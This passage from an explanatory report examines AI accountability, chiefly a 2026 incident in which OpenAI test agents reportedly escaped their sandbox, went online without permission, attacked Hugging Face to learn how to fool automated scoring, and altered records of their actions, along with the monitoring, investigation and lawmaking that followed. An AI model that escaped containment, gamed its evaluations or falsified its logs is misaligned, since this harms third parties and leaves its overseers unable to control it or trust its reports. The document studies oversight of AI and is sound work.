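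Replacing workers with AI could also make wrongdoing harder to prove. Irving Selikoff used a union's records to learn how many insulators had died, and those records existed because people did the work. Hajime Hosokawa, Merrell Williams and Richard Roll learned what they knew in jobs at Chisso, a law firm and Fujitsu, respectively. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people who could tell a journalist what they had seen. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may like AI officials because the AI would not defy orders out of personal conviction. Developers could build AI systems that report wrongdoing, but the systems' owners would decide whether to use them.

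In a podcast interview with Wilbin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said he expects voters to elect politicians who promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, and then to find that competition with other countries leaves those politicians no workable way to do it. Wilbin pointed out that people without jobs would have more time than ever to protest. Duvenaud answered that this would give governments a reason to restrict protest, because a state could not function with much of its population agitating full-time.

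There are reasons to doubt this forecast. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments treat them fairly generously, largely because they vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Established voting rights may therefore survive when a state depends less on its people economically. But Norway still taxes and employs its people, and pensioners have children who work, so neither example shows what would happen if a state hardly needed anyone.

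Some critics object that people have less control to lose than the theory assumes. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off an AI model tomorrow, they could not force it to, because the law protects the company's property and new laws take time. Wealth was concentrating power long before modern AI. The figures from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page support this objection, since fewer than half of the proposals that at least 80% of middle-income Americans favored became policy.

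Critics are right that the public does not steer AI directly now. But a large majority that cares enough can still elect legislators who will change the law, as Californians showed by taxing and restricting tobacco against the industry's wishes. The insurance argument depends only on this slower power, and the weakness of that power does not prove that losing it would do no harm.

### Who noticed and proved the attack on Hugging Face

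OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years, but others often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist.

The following sequence comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), with much of it originating in OpenAI's own report.

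| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide the test can continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
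| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

OpenAI's staff saw the early signs but did not recognise how serious they were. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and reported it to law enforcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were to blame. Hugging Face could reconstruct what had happened on its own servers, but OpenAI had the records that showed whose agents were responsible.

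OpenAI might well have found this out without Hugging Face's announcement, because one of its own monitoring tools raised another alert on 19 July. It is less clear that the public would have. Hugging Face was the victim and had customers to warn, but OpenAI was responsible and risked its reputation by disclosing the incident. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did.

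OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the nonprofit research groups Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on the inquiry. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected early accounts of why the attack happened. Journalists had reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. According to the investigators, the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Some also altered records of what they had done. A developer who protected only the answer key would therefore have missed much of the problem.

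OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Forlini says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) makes the same complaint, citing *The New York Times*, and says researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which suggested a broader operation than OpenAI had acknowledged. A letter from Representative Casar's office gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but objects that OpenAI chose the investigators and supervised their access. It adds that the investigators could not rule out errors in their own analysis, which relied partly on AI.

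METR had asked for much more in July. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so OpenAI could not have ruined it by withdrawing money, but OpenAI could have refused it access. Second Sight, the accountancy firm that the Post Office hired and later dismissed, was in a weaker position because it depended on the Post Office for both money and access.

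### Who acted on it

OpenAI made most of the immediate decisions. It tightened its monitoring, isolated its tests more strictly, and slowed the release of its next model. Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether it keeps its promises, so enforcement, the last of the five tasks, is left largely to the company.

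Campaigners and politicians put the attack on the agenda. On 31 July the consumer group Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley then opened an inquiry, calling OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complaining that its report left out important details.

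KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that legislators in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on safety rules among themselves. Although their states could pass laws, the legislators asked for a pact, presumably because it would be faster and would cover the whole industry.

Experts briefed politicians, as they had on lead and ozone. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, among the speakers due to address senators on 16 September. She had called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony two weeks after the briefing date. Even so, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress had only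 a remote chance of passing a safety law before the November election.

So far this looks like the early years of several older cases, with experts and insiders supplying the proof and a few politicians taking it up, but it has moved faster. The outside investigators reported only about six weeks after the attack, whereas British sub-postmasters waited more than a decade for a judge to examine Horizon. OpenAI deserves some credit for the speed, since Chisso hid its evidence for years.

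### Evaluators, new laws and public opinion

Outside researchers have since had longer visits. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI uses to watch its own agents, and had found new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year. Embedded evaluators can see much more than outside critics while still working for their own employers. Their access depends on an invitation, so they may hesitate to anger their hosts, though they have been willing to publish faults.

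California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. The public cannot read the incident reports. The Act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It would not have protected Merrell Williams, who copied the tobacco papers while working as a paralegal at an outside law firm.

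A second Californian proposal, SB 813, would set up independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that the bill was advancing in the legislature. These organisations could make outside checks routine, but their value would depend largely on who chose and paid them. Kehoe was also nominally independent, but the companies whose product he studied paid for his work.

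Most Americans already wanted rules before the attack. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a Pew survey that June, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

These polls are useful because they measured opinion before the scandal, so researchers did not have to infer it from a later reform. They do not show how many people would change their vote over AI. The 80% may also include people who want quite different rules, and support at that level often fails to change policy.

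Pew also found, in an April 2025 report, that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts knew more about the technology, and many of them earned their living from it. A panel of these experts, if it had replaced the public's judgment, would have started out much more optimistic about AI than the people it was supposed to protect.
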